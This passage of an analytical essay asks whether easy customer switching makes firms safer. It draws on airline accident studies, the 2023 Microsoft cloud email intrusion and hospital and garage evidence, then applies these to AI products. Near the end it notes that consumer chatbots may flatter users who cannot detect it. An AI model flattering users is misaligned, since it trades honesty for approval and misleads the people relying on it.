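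In the basic analysis, this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which also makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents, and it disappeared among the largest. Rose suggests that big airlines may find it easier to raise money or may face stricter inspection.

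Later research partly contradicts the earlier finding. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports Madsen's analysis of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, and accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's target. Madsen thinks managers who can just reach a target are tempted to trim safety spending, though probably not consciously. Both studies found that unusually high profits go with fewer accidents, but their findings conflict for airlines that are doing very badly.

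Neither study measured how easily passengers switch, so applying the findings to lock-in requires assuming that easy switching reduces airlines' profits. The history of US airlines gives a reason to doubt that the effect on safety is large. The government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, which let airlines compete on price, and Rose found no increase in accident risk afterwards. But airlines still had to meet federal safety standards, and crashes are impossible to hide. Price competition might have a different effect in a market with no inspectors and hidden failures.

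### A cloud provider that is hard to leave

Organisations that run their email, documents and user accounts on Microsoft's cloud can't quickly move them to another provider. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations that used Microsoft's cloud. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

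The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how this happened. When someone logs in, Microsoft's systems issue a digital token, signed with a secret key, that proves who the person is. The hackers could forge tokens because they had a signing key from 2016, which Microsoft had planned to retire in 2021 but hadn't. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let the hackers use it to open the mailboxes of companies and governments as well. Nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

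The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion through an alert its security staff had written, based on a log of who had opened which mailboxes. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers who paid for a premium licence, so those with a cheaper one lacked the record that would have shown them the problem. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide basic security logs at no extra charge.

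The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate and suggested that the company put security improvements ahead of new features. So a company may neglect security to ship features even when its customers can't easily leave, because it still wants to sell them more services and win new customers.

This one failure can't show that lock-in caused the neglect. The Board gave seven reasons for its verdict, and customers' difficulty in leaving was not among them. It found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Their customers presumably also face high switching costs, so lock-in by itself doesn't determine how careful a provider is. A provider with over a billion customers is also an especially valuable target, so it may suffer more attacks than an equally careless small company.

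Microsoft cooperated with the review but was slow to correct an inaccurate blog post about the cause. It admitted the inaccuracy to the Board in November 2023 but updated the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions. In May 2024, the company expanded a security programme and tied part of its senior executives' pay to it. The following month, its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the Board had identified.

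There seem to be no public figures on how many customers left because of the breach. Microsoft's cloud revenue kept growing, so it's unlikely that a large share left, though some could have. The visible pressure came from the government, which was a victim, a major customer and the investigator. Private customers with the same complaint couldn't have ordered an inquiry.

### What explains the differences

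The table lists these markets, with the result most relevant to safety in the last column. The units differ too much to compare the sizes of the results.

| Market | How easily can customers leave? | Can buyers see safety? | Who is harmed? | Is the price free to fall? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York emissions tests | Easily, if another garage is near | They see the result and want a pass | The public | No | One more rival gets about 1 in 100 failing cars through |
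| English hospitals from 2006 | More easily than before, for planned care | Partly, through doctors and published data | Patients | No | Heart attack mortality fell 0.31 points a year faster with one standard deviation more competition |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Bulk buyers could move contracts; patients had little choice | Waiting times yes, quality of care hardly | Patients | Yes | More competition went with higher heart attack mortality |
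| US hospitals after data breaches | Depends on local alternatives | Yes, after legal notice of a breach | Patients | Partly; insurers pay most bills | Fewer visits over three years, only in competitive markets |
| US airlines | Easily, on routes with several airlines | Hardly, until a crash | Passengers, crew and people on the ground | Only after 1978 | A margin 7.6 points higher went with 7.4% fewer accidents |
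| Microsoft's cloud | With difficulty | Hardly; a key log cost extra | Customers and the people they write to | Yes | None measured; a review found inadequate security |

Six markets are far too few for a statistical test of four possible causes, especially since researchers tend to study markets where they suspect a problem. Comparing pairs of similar markets is more informative.

At New York's emissions-testing garages and England's hospitals after 2006, customers could switch easily and prices were fixed. Competition made the garages less honest and probably made the hospitals better, so neither easy switching nor fixed prices can explain the opposite results. The obvious difference is that patients want to survive, while drivers want their cars to pass, and other people breathe the exhaust. When customers and the public want opposite things, a firm that tries harder to please its customers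 does the public more harm.

Lock-in can even protect the public in that situation. Among garages with no rival within two blocks, 10.9% were in the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1% of other garages. Fleet garages, which had no outside customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when rivals were nearby.

The ease of leaving mattered in both kinds of market, however. Only drivers who were likely to switch got more lenient treatment when garages had more rivals, and only hospitals with local competitors lost patients after breaches. Easy switching therefore seems to make firms respond more strongly to whatever customers notice and want, which may be safety, leniency or a short wait.

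Visibility also seems important, though the evidence is weaker. English hospitals did better when buyers had more information, but prices became fixed at the same time, so the information may not explain the improvement. The US breach study covers a period when the law made most breaches public, so it can't show how many patients would have left without that information. Patients probably couldn't have reacted to a breach they never heard about, but nobody has measured how much disclosure mattered here.

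The role of prices remains unclear. Fixed prices were associated with both good and bad results. Unregulated prices were associated with worse hospital care in the 1990s but no measurable rise in airline accidents. Fixed prices seem to push firms to compete on something other than price, which helps only if customers choose well.

The evidence about harm to outsiders comes mainly from the garages, where customers wanted the harmful service. None of these studies tests a market in which customers are merely indifferent to such harm, as most AI users probably are.

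### Where AI products fit

The next table covers three AI products using the same columns. No one has measured how switching affects safety for any of them, so the last column gives the closest evidence from AI itself.

| Product | How easily can customers leave? | Can buyers see safety? | Who is harmed? | Is the price free to fall? | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbots | Easily, apart from habit and stored memory | Obvious errors yes; subtle flattery and careless testing no | Users and outsiders | Yes, and free versions exist | Some experiments in which users prefer flattery |
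| Model APIs | Easily through a router, less so with tuned prompts | Accuracy on their own tasks, speed and downtime yes; misuse risk hardly | Developers, their users and outsiders | Yes | Frequent changes in the most-used model |
| Embedded enterprise agents | With difficulty | Partly, through audits and contract terms | The client company, its customers and outsiders | Yes before signing, less so afterwards | Almost none |

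A consumer chatbot that tells people they are right resembles a garage that passes every car it inspects. Both please their customers, and a stricter competitor risks losing business. The analogy's weakest point is that drivers knowingly seek a lenient test, while chatbot users often can't tell that they are being flattered. Better information might therefore change what chatbot users choose, but it wouldn't make drivers prefer a failed test.

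The analogy also fits criminal misuse poorly. Nearly every driver wants to pass, but few subscribers want help with fraud, so a company that refuses such requests loses little business unless its safeguards also block many harmless ones.

The market for model APIs most resembles the one for English hospitals in the 1990s, where professional buyers compared providers on price and easily measured qualities, and providers may have neglected the rest. Unlike a health authority, though, a developer can test providers directly, for example by sending the same hundred requests to five models in a morning. Reliability therefore probably suffers less when developers shop around than the hospital evidence suggests. That evidence is more relevant to problems that a developer's own tests don't cover, such as how easily a criminal could misuse the model.

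If API prices fall close to cost, the airline evidence also becomes relevant. The comparison is weakest on funding, because a small airline with poor profits may be unable to pay for maintenance, while an AI company can lose money for years and still pay for safety tests as long as investors support it. The risk would be greater for a provider that had lost its investors' support or, if Madsen is right, one about to narrowly miss a financial target.

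Microsoft's cloud is the closest match for embedded enterprise agents. A client that has given an agent access to its files and accounts depends on security it can't fully inspect, and the US breach study suggests that few clients would leave after a failure if they had no convenient alternative. The analogy is weakest on timing, because Microsoft had a huge base of established customers in 2023, whereas many companies are still choosing their first agent. Before signing, these companies can demand security logs, audits and an affordable way to leave, and can refuse the deal if they don't get them. Those terms would be much harder to get once the agent ran half their processes.
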